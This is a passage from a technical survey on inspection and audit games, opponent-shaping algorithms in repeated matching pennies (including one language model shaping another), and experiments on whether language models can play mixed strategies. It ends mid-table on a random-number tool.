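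With three periods, saving the visit while the other side complies leads to the two-period game, so −1/3 replaces the zero in the table. The inspector then inspects in the first period with probability 1/4, and the value falls to −1/2. If the visit is still unused in the second period, the inspector uses it then with probability 1/3. The visit therefore takes place in the first, second or third period with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The last period gets extra weight because anyone who waits until then can see whether the visit is still unused. With one visit over n periods, the value is −(n − 1)/(n + 1), or about −0.82 for ten periods.

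*Recursive Inspection Games* solves the problem for any number of visits and planned violations, with a different reward for each violation. The inspector's best schedule depends only on how many periods and visits are left, but this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. The inspector can then follow the schedule without knowing whether a violation took place in a period without a visit, which inspectors normally don't learn.

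Commitment also helps when a caught violation is bad for the inspector, for instance because it shows that the inspection regime has failed. Suppose the inspector's payoff from a catch in the two-period game is −0.5 instead of 1. Without commitment, the inspected party violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's average payoff is −2/3. If the inspector commits to the same schedule as before, the inspected party complies while the visit remains and violates only after seeing that it has been used. The total probability of a violation falls from 7/9 to 1/3, and the inspector's average loss halves to 1/3.

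### Cycles in populations

If the inspector does not commit to an inspection rate, proofs about gradient learners suggest that inspections and violations will rise and fall in cycles. Tsebelis argues that short-sighted adaptive behaviour supports the same equilibrium as full rationality. If learners cycle, however, their rates match that equilibrium only when averaged over time.

Ishikawa and Fontanari model a population of citizens and a population of inspectors. At each step, two citizens and two inspectors form two citizen-inspector pairs and play the game. If one citizen earned less than the other, he may then copy the other's strategy, with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. One of the inspectors follows the same rule with the other inspector. In very large populations, this produces replicator dynamics, and the violation rate averages exactly k/r over each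 complete cycle, whatever the penalty.

The penalty does change the size of the swings. Suppose the two populations are equally large, and that half the citizens violate and half the inspectors inspect at the start. With the payoffs used above, their equations give violation rates that swing between 2.4% and 68% for a penalty of 8, and between 0.04% and 92% for a penalty of 16. Both average 25%. (The second cycle is larger partly because an initial inspection rate of 50% is further from 12.5% than from 25%.)

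In a population of 1,000 citizens, 0.04% is less than one person, so violators would probably die out at the bottom of the first swing. Violation could then never return, because citizens only copy one another. This is the model's proposed resolution of the penalty paradox. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, running each setting 100,000 times. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was very large. It also died out when the penalty was only slightly larger than the gain from crime, because the inspectors tended to drift until all of them inspected, which left criminals worse off than other citizens. At intermediate penalties, criminals were more likely to take over the whole population.

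When inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the penalty again has no effect, and the outcome depends on the starting point. If fewer than 25% of citizens violate at first, inspectors do better by not inspecting, so they all soon stop, and eventually every citizen violates. If more than 25% violate at first, all the inspectors start inspecting and crime disappears.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Under pure imitation, a strategy that dies out never returns, but if everyone complied and nobody inspected, a single citizen who tried a violation would profit and others would copy it. The model also uses one payoff scale for both populations, so a larger penalty makes citizens react faster relative to inspectors. If the copying probabilities were instead scaled by the largest possible payoff difference within each population, doubling the penalty in the example above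 would lower the minimum violation rate only from 4.2% to 2.3%, leaving about 23 violators out of 1,000 instead of fewer than one. In this model, penalties can therefore affect which strategies survive in a finite population, but the effect depends on how fast each side learns.

### Optimal audit rates

Recent work on audits again assumes that the inspecting authority commits to a policy, and it allows for many different agents. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers an authority, such as a benefits agency, that announces an audit rate for each kind of claim. The paper assumes that applicants then play the equilibrium that is worst for the agency. Maschler instead assumes that an indifferent party complies.

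In one example from Das and colleagues, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. A false claim for 2 carries a penalty of 4 if an audit finds it, and each audit costs the agency 1. Suppose the agency audits a fraction a of claims for 2 and no others. Lying earns 2 − 4a on average and honesty earns 1, so applicants with the smaller entitlement lie if a is below 25%. With the example's values for honest and false claims, the agency's average payoff per applicant is a below that threshold and 2 − a/2 above it. The payoff therefore approaches 1.875 as the rate falls towards 25%, but drops to 0.25 at exactly 25%, where these applicants earn the same from lying as from honesty and may all lie. No rate is optimal, because the agency could always do better by moving slightly closer to 25% from above. Das and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding rates as close to the optimum as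 desired.

They also prove that a higher penalty never hurts an agency that can commit. In the example, doubling the penalty to 8 moves the threshold to 12.5% and raises the limit to about 1.94. Adjusting the rates after seeing the overall mix of claims gives no advantage if each applicant is too small to affect that mix and a further technical condition holds. If the mix of applicants is unknown and changes from round to round, an agency can learn its rates with total regret that grows only as the square root of the number of rounds.

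Announced audits can also help the inspected party. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model an AI company that must remove people's data from a trained model on request, which is called *machine unlearning*. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, and an auditor may not detect poor removal. They prove that auditing is more cost-effective when the auditor discloses its inspection intensity in advance than when the company has to guess it. In their experiments, both the auditor and the company did better with disclosure.

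## Simulations of opponent shaping in repeated matching pennies

*Opponent shaping* means choosing one's behaviour for its effect on what a learning opponent will learn, and an agent that does this is a *shaper*. An inspector can influence the other side by announcing an inspection rate, but a shaper doesn't need to announce anything because the opponent learns from its moves. The shaper in the proofs about exploitation fully knows the opponent's learning rule, but researchers have also run simulations to train shapers that have to discover how the opponent learns.

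Most of this research is about games in which shaping can help both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced a shaping algorithm, LOLA. They found that two LOLA agents usually learn to cooperate in the repeated version, while two naive learners learn to defect.

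Matching pennies is zero-sum, so a shaper can gain only what its opponent loses, and it gains nothing from an opponent who keeps playing heads and tails with equal probability. Shaping is therefore useful only for exploiting a learner who strays from 50/50 or for keeping the shaper from being exploited.

### How LOLA changes the gradient

As before, let x and y be how far the matcher's and the mismatcher's probabilities of heads are above one half, so that the matcher's average payoff is 4xy. A naive matcher treats y as fixed and follows the gradient 4y. A LOLA matcher assumes that the mismatcher is about to take one naive step, and looks at its own payoff after that step. If the mismatcher's learning rate is η, the step moves y to y − 4ηx, and the matcher's payoff becomes

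4x(y − 4ηx) = 4xy − 16ηx².

The new term penalises leaning towards either side, because the mismatcher will move to exploit any lean. The gradient is now 4y − 32ηx.

The formula in the original paper, 4y − 16ηx, subtracts only half as much. The 32ηx is the sum of two equal parts. One arises because the matcher's lean changes where the mismatcher will move, and the other because the matcher responds to the mismatcher's new position instead of the old one. Foerster and colleagues keep only the first part, which is the actual shaping. An older algorithm, LookAhead, keeps only the second part, so it does no shaping, but it gives the same formula in this game. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) uses both parts.

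If both players follow the original version,

dx/dt = 4y − 16ηx and dy/dt = −4x − 16ηy.

The squared distance from equilibrium falls at a rate of 32η times its current value, so the naive learners' circle becomes an inward spiral. Close to 50/50, these equations are the same as those for an entropy bonus of τ = 4η. With steps of 0.05 and η = 0.05, each player keeps 96% of its own lean and adds or subtracts 20% of the opponent's, as in the extragradient method, and the distance shrinks by about 2% a step. The full version shrinks it by about 6% a step. In the one-shot game, LOLA therefore stabilises play in the same way as methods that were not designed to influence an opponent.

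The choice of version matters more when only one player uses LOLA. Against a naive mismatcher with the same step size of 0.05, the original version just cancels the outward drift, and the two players keep circling. With the full version, their distance from equilibrium shrinks by an average of 2% a step.

### LOLA in the repeated game

Foerster and colleagues ran their experiments on a repeated game in which agents remember the previous round. Each agent has five probabilities of playing heads, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents either calculated their gradients exactly or estimated them from sampled games. The table shows the results at the end of 50 training runs.

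| Pair of learners | Gradients | Playing the equilibrium | Standard deviation of reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA | Exact | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive | Estimated | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA | Estimated | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The average reward was zero for every pair, as expected when both agents learn in the same way, so the standard deviation is more informative. With exact gradients, naive learners ended up with nearly deterministic strategies, and in a typical run one side finished up winning about 0.37 a round, which corresponds to guessing right 68% of the time. The same calculation gives 51% for LOLA.

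To achieve this stability, a LOLA agent needs to know the opponent's payoffs and exact move probabilities, which an adversary would normally hide. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates the opponent's strategy from its moves. In a grid game about collecting coins, this version learned less reliably than the one with full access.

LOLA also played in a tournament against several other learning algorithms, including WoLF. It scored highest in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies, which is reasonable for a method that mainly keeps its user near 50/50.

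### When both players shape

Each LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. The error does little harm when the steps are small, but it grows with the step size. In the one-shot game, two agents using the full version with a step size of 0.25 overcorrect so much that their distance from equilibrium increases by 41% per step. Willi and colleagues found the same problem in their matching-pennies simulations, where LOLA mostly failed to converge when the assumed learning rate was high.

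One remedy is to assume that the opponent is also a LOLA agent, though this leads to an infinite regress because that opponent should assume the same about the first agent. Each extra level of reasoning improves the agents' predictions of each other only if the learning rate is low enough. In the one-shot example, successive levels converge for learning rates below about 0.18 and diverge above that.

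Willi and colleagues measured how far each agent's update was from the one that would have been right given what the other agent was really about to do. With an assumed learning rate of 1, going from the first level of reasoning to the fourth cut this error from 9 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁹. With a rate of 10, the same change raised it from 0.06 to 6.56. (Their agents adjust the log-odds of heads, so these rates aren't comparable with the step sizes above.)

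The paper's own method, COLA, avoids the levels. It trains a pair of neural networks to produce two updates, each correct given the other. At the rate of 10, this reduced the error to about 0.002, and play converged faster than at low rates.

In the one-shot game, a mutually correct pair of updates with a step size of 0.25 sets the new x to (x + y)/3 and the new y to (y − x)/3, so each step cuts the distance from equilibrium by 53%. Willi and colleagues prove that every linear pair of mutually correct updates in this game converges at any learning rate, and converges faster at higher rates.

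Neither shaper ends up with a net gain in these examples, because the longer game in which each player tries to influence the other's learning is also zero-sum, and either player can guarantee an average payoff of zero by ignoring the opponent and choosing heads or tails with equal probability every round. More sophisticated shaping can therefore gain only against an opponent who doesn't use this strategy.

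### Exploiting a learner over many updates

LOLA looks one update ahead, while M-FOS, the shaper introduced in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), plans over 100 updates. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one larger game. In each turn of the larger game, the shaper chooses a complete strategy for repeated matching pennies, both players collect their average payoff, and the opponent makes one learning update. A small neural network takes both players' latest strategies and produces the shaper's next one.

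The network learns by trial and error to earn as much as possible over all 100 updates. Lu and colleagues trained it both with PPO and with a genetic algorithm and reported the better result. M-FOS is not given the opponent's learning rule, but in these small games it receives the opponent's exact probabilities after every update, which an ordinary observer could not know.

The table gives the average payoff per round to the agent named in each row. M-MAML is a comparison method that learns a good starting strategy and then follows the naive gradient.

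| | Against M-FOS | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against M-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| **Naive** | −0.20 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| **LOLA** | −0.19 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| **M-MAML** | −0.22 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0 |

A gain of 0.20 is equivalent to guessing the naive learner's move correctly 60% of the time, and LOLA's gain of 0.02 is equivalent to 51%. The genetic algorithm produced a weaker M-FOS, which won only 0.13 a round from the naive learner and 0.10 from LOLA, so the amount a shaper wins depends a good deal on how it is trained. A better optimiser might produce a shaper that wins more than 0.20.

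Lu and colleagues plotted how the strategies changed. LOLA gradually brings the naive learner to equilibrium, after which neither side earns anything. M-FOS instead keeps the learner moving round the cycle and stays ahead of it, so the learner never settles at 50/50.

The earlier example of a gradient learner who loses to an alternating opponent shows how opponent shaping can raise a player's winnings. By alternating heads and tails against a naive mismatcher with a step size of 0.05, a matcher can keep moving the learner between 55% and 45% heads, and wins 0.1 a round. Each update overshoots the 50% equilibrium, so the learner never improves.

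In this example, if the learner's step size is s, no opponent can average a gain of more than 2s a round in the long run. This is because the matcher's gain in each round is the fall in y² divided by 2s, plus at most 2s, and the falls can't add up to more than 1/4. A slow learner therefore loses less to a shaper once it is near equilibrium, much as with multiplicative weights.

LOLA's correction doesn't help against this kind of opponent. A mismatcher using the full version would swing between about 55.2% and 44.8% heads and lose 0.104 a round, slightly more than the naive learner. This fits M-FOS's nearly equal gains against naive and LOLA learners, although its opponents had more complicated strategies and these numbers don't apply to them.

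The naive learner loses to plain alternation because it only follows its gradient and never looks for a pattern in the opponent's moves.

For the match between two M-FOS agents, Lu and colleagues first trained the agents against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. The average payoff of zero fits the argument about mutual shaping, but it is weak evidence that the agents had learned to play each action half the time, because two naive learners also average zero while they cycle.

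### What a shaper has to remember

A shaper that can't see the opponent's probabilities has to infer them from moves. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified M-FOS into Shaper, an agent consisting of a single recurrent neural network. Shaper carries an internal state from one round to the next, including across the opponent's updates, and clears it when a new opponent arrives.

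Khan and colleagues distinguish two things a shaper might remember. *History* is what has happened in the current episode, which is the block of rounds between two of the opponent's updates. *Context* also covers earlier episodes, so it includes how the opponent changed after each update.

A shaper without memory has to use one fixed strategy while its opponent learns, so the opponent can learn a best response and the shaper can do no better than 50/50. This matches the simulations, in which the Good Shepherd, an earlier shaping method without memory, earned 0.0 a round against naive learners, while M-FOS earned 0.8 and Shaper 0.9. These naive learners used PPO on sampled games rather than exact gradients, which may partly explain why the gains are so much larger than the 0.20 in the earlier M-FOS experiment. Each result is an average over 20 newly initialised opponents.

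Another test cleared Shaper's internal state after every episode, so that it could use history but not context:

| Rounds per episode | Full Shaper | State cleared after each episode |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a 100-round episode, an agent can work out the opponent's current strategy from the first few rounds and exploit it for the rest. It can do this without influencing the opponent's learning or even knowing anything about it. A two-round episode leaves almost no time to observe the opponent, so the agent must rely on what it learned about the opponent in earlier episodes.

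Even the two-round result doesn't prove that Shaper steers its opponent. Shaper could instead be predicting how the opponent will play after its next update and countering that. Steering and prediction are hard to tell apart in matching pennies, because every winning move also pushes the opponent away from its current strategy.

Khan and colleagues also tried a much harder version of the game, in which agents move about a grid, see only part of it, and collect two kinds of coin. When two agents meet, the mix of coins each has collected serves as its mixed strategy. Shaper won an average of only 0.14 per episode, compared with 0.11 for the better version of M-FOS and zero for the Good Shepherd. An agent trained against another ordinary learner and then frozen lost 0.17 per episode to a fresh learner, so a player can safely stop learning only if it has reached the equilibrium.

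In the same grid with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its opponent 21.5, while two ordinary learners earned about 5.6 each. Both players therefore did better than the ordinary learners, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

### A language model shaping another

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model can shape another. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters. The prompt contained the payoffs, the previous round's moves and an instruction to reply only with H or T. Each reply was a single token drawn from the model's output probabilities, so those probabilities were its mixed strategy. Tokens other than H or T incurred a penalty and didn't count as moves, but they occurred in only 0.1% of cases.

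Both players trained with PPO. Each episode lasted 20 rounds and ran in five parallel copies. The naive learner updated its parameters after every episode to raise its reward per episode. The shaper, which used a method called ShapeLLM, updated only once every five episodes to raise its total reward over all five, so each of its updates came after five of its opponent's. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of how often each of the four outcomes had occurred so far in the five episodes.

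Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, then had each trained pair play 100 games of 20 rounds. The shaper is the player who wants to match.

| Pair | First player's average per round | Second player's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.03 ± 0.09 |
| Naive learner with outcome counts, naive learner | −0.05 ± 0.09 | 0.05 ± 0.09 |
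| Shaper, naive learner | 0.99 ± 0.01 | −0.99 ± 0.01 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals across the seeds. A gain of 0.99 means the shaper made the right move in 99.5% of rounds.

The result held when the experimenters varied the set-up. They relabelled the victim's two actions with other letters, which changed its initial probability of heads to roughly 75%, 50% or 25%. Shapers trained against these opponents earned between 0.96 and 0.99. Shapers earned 0.94 when the prompt presented the payoffs as a table and 0.98 when it listed the actions in reverse order. Results were similar in games of 50 or 100 rounds.

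By the end of training, the outcomes two heads and two tails occurred equally often. The victim therefore played heads in about half of all rounds, as the equilibrium requires, but lost nearly every round. This would happen if the victim switched sides after each loss, alternating like the predictable player described earlier.

The frequencies are averages over five runs, though, so some runs may have favoured heads and others tails. If every run had settled on one side, the average split could be no more even than 60 to 40, so at least one run probably used both.

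### Shaping or prediction

The victim chose its moves using only the outcome of the previous round, which the shaper could also see. To lose 99.5% of rounds, it must have played almost deterministically after each outcome that occurred. By the time of the evaluation, a fixed table of five moves, one for the opening round and one for each possible previous outcome, would have beaten it just as well as a trained shaper. The score of 0.99 measures how predictable the victim had become, but whether the shaper made it predictable depends on what happened in training.

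Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode, but that learner did no better than it had without the count (second row of the results table). Extra information about past moves therefore isn't enough by itself to improve a learner's results.

But the shaper also differed from this player in two ways that are part of shaping. Its counts carried over from one episode to the next, and it trained for total reward over five of the opponent's updates. A third difference, which is not part of shaping, was its learning rate. This was about 2.4 times the opponent's, and between 1.7 and 45 times in variations on the experiment. A faster learner may be able to track a slower one and exploit its habits without planning to influence it. An ordinary learner with the shaper's learning rate would be a useful control.

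The shaper may also have pushed the victim in a direction it already tended to go, so it is unclear how much shaping the victim needed. With the settings used for the other games, two naive learners in matching pennies became deterministic without a shaper, as the theory predicts for naive learners that take finite steps. Garcia Segura and colleagues therefore cut the naive learners' learning rate tenfold, among other changes, to keep them near the mixed equilibrium.

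It is harder to explain why the victim stayed there, since it kept learning while losing almost every round and would have won by switching to the other side. It probably stayed because it had almost stopped trying the other side. PPO learns from the moves an agent actually makes. The victim won about one round in 200 and each update used 100 rounds, so it saw an average of one win every two updates.

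A learner with guaranteed low regret could not have kept losing this heavily for long. If the shaper played heads and tails equally often, the victim would have earned about zero by sticking to either action, so its regret was about 0.99 a round. The proved limits on exploiting low-regret learners don't apply to a PPO learner that has stopped exploring.

The experiment also does not show whether a shaper trained this way could beat an unfamiliar opponent. Garcia Segura and colleagues evaluated each shaper only against the learner it had trained with, and trained a new shaper whenever they changed the opponent. M-FOS and Shaper had to exploit learners that started from new random strategies, which is a stricter test of shaping as a general skill.

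The victim was also unusually easy to exploit, because it was a single small model that answered with one token, without reasoning, and had a memory of only one round. A model with access to the full record of the game would have a fair chance of detecting that it had lost 99 rounds out of 100. Garcia Segura and colleagues list the single small model and the fixed action tokens among their limitations, and suggest that larger models might be less vulnerable as victims or more capable as shapers.

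An entropy bonus is an obvious defence to try because it discourages a learner from playing deterministically. The simulations used a PPO library that doesn't include one. Some of the other games added a bonus for the two permitted tokens to make the shaper explore, but the matching-pennies runs did not.

All the agents did have a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. This is a poor substitute in matching pennies, because the original model does not play 50/50. With N and M as the labels for heads and tails, for example, it played heads between 13% and 36% of the time, depending on the last round. The penalty therefore pulls the learner towards a lopsided strategy, which an opponent could exploit even if the learner drew each move at random with those probabilities.

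## Experiments on whether language models can randomise

The victim in the shaping experiment answered with a single randomly drawn token (a word or part of a word). Many language models now write out some reasoning before they answer. They still draw each token at random, which could help them play mixed strategies, but the reasoning usually determines the answer before they write it. After a paragraph arguing for tails, for example, the word "tails" has a probability close to one.

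If a model samples a different token early in its reasoning, it can reach a different conclusion, so repeated runs may disagree. How often they disagree depends on which arguments the model tends to produce, and there is no reason for that rate to match an equilibrium. According to Foster, Alonso Silva found in 2024 that models could state the equilibrium of matching pennies but did not play it. Foster's own experiments, from November 2026, separate choosing a mixed strategy from carrying it out.

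### Selecting a strategy

The selection test uses the game with dollar prizes. Raising k, the multiplier on Row's prize for Top and Left, should change only Column's mix of moves. Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8.

Three of the six models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, have open weights and about 30 billion parameters each. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial. The prompt describes a one-time choice against "another participant" and lists what both players earn from every outcome. It does not state the equilibrium or tell the model to randomise. The models made each decision in a new conversation. Foster used twelve versions of each prompt, varying the letters that stand for the actions and the order of the actions. The table shows how the models played when they reasoned before choosing.

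| Model | Top as Row, k = 8 | Left as Column, k = 4 | Left as Column, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

As Row, all six models went for the large prize almost every time, much as human subjects do. With a base prize of $10, an opponent who expects this plays Right and earns close to $20 a round, compared with $15 in equilibrium.

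At k = 2, which is ordinary matching pennies, every model's share of Top was close to 50%, but only because half the prompts listed Top first. As Row, the models almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432, and each commercial model did so in at least 348 of 360. Anyone who knew the order in the prompt could have predicted at least 96% of the choices.

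The models' replies mostly showed knowledge of the theory. Foster read 68 replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8. All 12 of Qwen's, all 16 of Gemma's and all 20 of Haiku's (all 20 as Column) worked out an equilibrium mix, though a few of Haiku's made mistakes, and then argued for a single action. Replies that chose Right as Column often cited Right's larger equilibrium probability. Those that chose Left said that both actions earn the same and broke the tie by picking the one with higher joint earnings. One of Gemma's replies said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

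This explains how Haiku and Gemma came fairly close to the equilibrium as Column at k = 8. Their replies varied because they sometimes followed one argument and sometimes the other. This makes them unpredictable to an opponent who can't see the reasoning, and the prompt version made little difference to that unpredictability at k = 4 and k = 8. But the closeness at k = 8 looks like luck, because the frequencies hardly changed between k = 4 and k = 8, while the equilibrium probability halves.

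Gemini's replies had a different flaw, which was that its predictions in the two roles were inconsistent. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, so it played Right, and Top is a bad choice against a Column player who always plays Right. At a base prize of $100, 13% of Gemini's replies also mentioned Goeree or Holt, the economists who first ran the experiment. Some of the resemblance between models and human subjects may therefore come from published results in the training data.

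Picking one action instead of randomising can be reasonable in a game that really happens once, but not when the same model makes the same decision for many users, because an opponent can then learn its habits from other games. In a one-off game nobody can learn those habits, and against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, both actions earn the same. The prompt also did not ask the models to maximise their earnings, and nobody paid them. Multiplying all prizes by ten moved no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points, but because the prizes were not paid, this is weak evidence of how the models would respond to real stakes.

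### Following prescribed probabilities

In Foster's second task, the model must choose one letter with a probability given in the prompt, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter otherwise. The task has no opponent or prizes, so the model can go wrong only in carrying out the instruction.

When the two letters had unequal probabilities, the reasoning models nearly always gave the likelier one. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen did so in every reply, and Luna in all but 6 of 960. Nemotron gave the less likely letter in 46 of 3,840 replies, when correct play would have produced it about 666 times. The models' average gaps between observed and prescribed frequencies were 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A player who always gave the likelier letter and split evenly at 50% would have an average gap of 15.4 points on the same nine targets, so the models did no better. Most of their error above 15.4 points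 came from the 50% case, where Luna chose the letter named in the instruction 84% of the time and Nemotron 90%.

Reasoning made this worse for Qwen, whose error rose from 9.1 points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first. Many replies described an imaginary draw, such as the number a die had landed on. A keyword search found such outcomes in 82% of Nemotron's replies, but it almost always chose the likelier letter. The model makes up the result of the draw as it writes, so it can easily pick one that gives the likelier letter.

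Earlier and larger models behaved the same way. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, with 100 separate calls for each value of p. At p = 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" twice in 100 calls. All eight models switched abruptly from nearly always "0" to nearly always "1" as p passed 50%. At exactly 50%, the answer depended on which word the model preferred. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred "sun" to "moon", for example, but lowering the probability of "sun" to 49% eliminated this preference. Foster cites several papers, including one by Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), that found the same tendency for models to return the most probable value when asked for a random sample.

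The problem persists even when a model works out the probabilities itself. In one of Yang and Zhang's prompts, a fragment of genetic code fits two genes equally well, and the model has to assign it to one of them so that the totals reflect how active each gene is. Five models correctly concluded that gene A should get 40% of such fragments, but then assigned it almost none.

The same five models also played a one-time matching-pennies game in which the matcher wins or loses $1.50 by playing heads and $1 by playing tails. The prompt gave the payoffs but not the equilibrium, in which the matcher plays heads 40% of the time. The models worked out the right strategy in their reasoning but did not follow it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again jumped from one action to the other as Yang and Zhang varied the payoffs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 responded less regularly.

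When Yang and Zhang presented the game as a start-up choosing between a luxury and an affordable product, the models considered the equilibrium less often and tried to outguess the rival instead. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would expect the start-up to want the bigger prize and would block it, so the start-up should choose the other product. This choice loses to a rival who follows the same reasoning one step further.

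Yang and Zhang suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on questions with a single correct answer. They did not test this, but a simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose the correct answer is "1" in 60% of training cases, with nothing to tell the cases apart, and the model is rewarded for matching it. Always answering "1" earns the reward 60% of the time, while answering "1" in 60% of cases earns it 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Training on that reward therefore teaches the model to give the more likely answer every time, even if it started with the right probabilities.

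An obvious thing to try is raising the *temperature*, T. This setting raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If "heads" has a probability of 90% at T = 1, it has 75% at T = 2 and 99% at T = 0.5. Higher temperatures therefore push a choice between two tokens towards 50/50, whatever the target probabilities are. They also do not help when an option's probability is practically zero.

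Foster varied the temperature only for open models that answered immediately. When Gemma played Column at k = 8, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased its share of Left from 28% to 32%, further from the equilibrium of 12.5%. Qwen's error on prescribed probabilities fell from 17.6 to 9.1 points as the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1, then stopped falling. At still higher temperatures, too many replies were invalid for the results to be useful. Yang and Zhang found that the highest available temperature made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

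### Runs of choices

A model that sees its earlier choices can bring their frequencies closer to the prescribed probabilities. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with the same probabilities and a record of its choices so far. At 50%, five of the six models chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time, but they did it by alternating, switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. In ordinary matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would gain an average of 0.6 to 0.98 a round against these models. The sixth, Nemotron, switched only 41% of the time and still chose the named letter 65% of the time.

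All 48 of Gemma's sequences at 50% contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen's. A fair coin would produce an exact split in about 12 of 48. When the prescribed probability was one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences and Qwen in 41. Independent draws would again give about 12. These two models treated the probability as a quota, so an opponent who counts the letters used so far can predict every remaining choice once one letter's quota is full. The other four models mostly kept choosing the more likely letter, even when given the record of their earlier choices.

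Yang and Zhang saw the same compensation within a single reply. When they asked for two answers, each with a 49% chance of being "1", the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". When they asked for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being "1", most models usually gave exactly one "1", which independent draws would produce only 35% of the time.

In a repeated game, this habit can look like equilibrium play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models play 50 rounds of matching pennies against copies of themselves. The prompt names the game, states that the only equilibrium is 50/50, and shows all previous rounds. When asked for an immediate answer, Llama-3-70B and two Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters ended up very close to 50/50 by alternating at a high rate. The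 much smaller Llama-3-8B drifted towards one action. (Foster cites this work, under an earlier title, as evidence that models settle on nearly pure play, but in the revised version that describes only the 8B model.)

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also ran the game with the models always giving their most probable answer. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B then each alternated between heads and tails in sync with their copies, so the coins matched in all 50 rounds and the matcher won every time. The mismatcher kept to this pattern even though its prompt contained the correct payoffs and the record of its losses. Both players chose heads exactly 50% of the time, so the paper's measure of distance from equilibrium was zero.

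The models may have reached those frequencies partly because the prompt stated the equilibrium. In twelve randomly generated games that had only a mixed equilibrium, none of the four models came near it when the prompt used neutral labels and left the equilibrium out. The "circuit" in the paper's title is a direction in the internal activations of Llama-3-8B that controls whether the model cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Pushing the activations along this direction gave no control over choices in matching pennies, so the circuit does not explain the failure to randomise.

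In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including matching pennies over 20 rounds. The prompt template gives the rules and payoffs, the number of rounds and all past moves, then asks for the next move. It does not mention an equilibrium. Affonso gives the most favourable report, concluding that the models approximate the mixed equilibrium.

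That conclusion is compatible with very predictable play. Affonso summarises games of this type by how often the players' choices coincide and how often they choose a preferred option, and a player who alternates would score well on both measures. The experiment also randomised the labels and order of the options. As in Foster's game at k = 2, this pushes average frequencies towards 50% even if every model always picks the first option. All the moves are public, so it would be easy to check how well each one predicts the next.

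### A random-number tool

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt let each model choose whether and how to use it, up to four times.

The random-number tool solved the problem when the probabilities were prescribed. All six models used it in more than 99% of decisions, nearly always by choosing the named letter if the number was below that letter's probability. The average error fell to between 2.1 and 3.0 points for the commercial models and between 0.9 and 1.4 for the open ones. Even perfect randomising would produce errors of about 2.5 and 1.3 points, respectively, because the number of replies was limited.

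The results in the game were much more mixed. The last two columns of the table show how much an opponent could earn above its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes. The other columns are for k = 8 with the tool available.

| Model | Decisions with a draw | Top as Row | Left as Column | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 55.0% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
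| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 58.3% | 15.6% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
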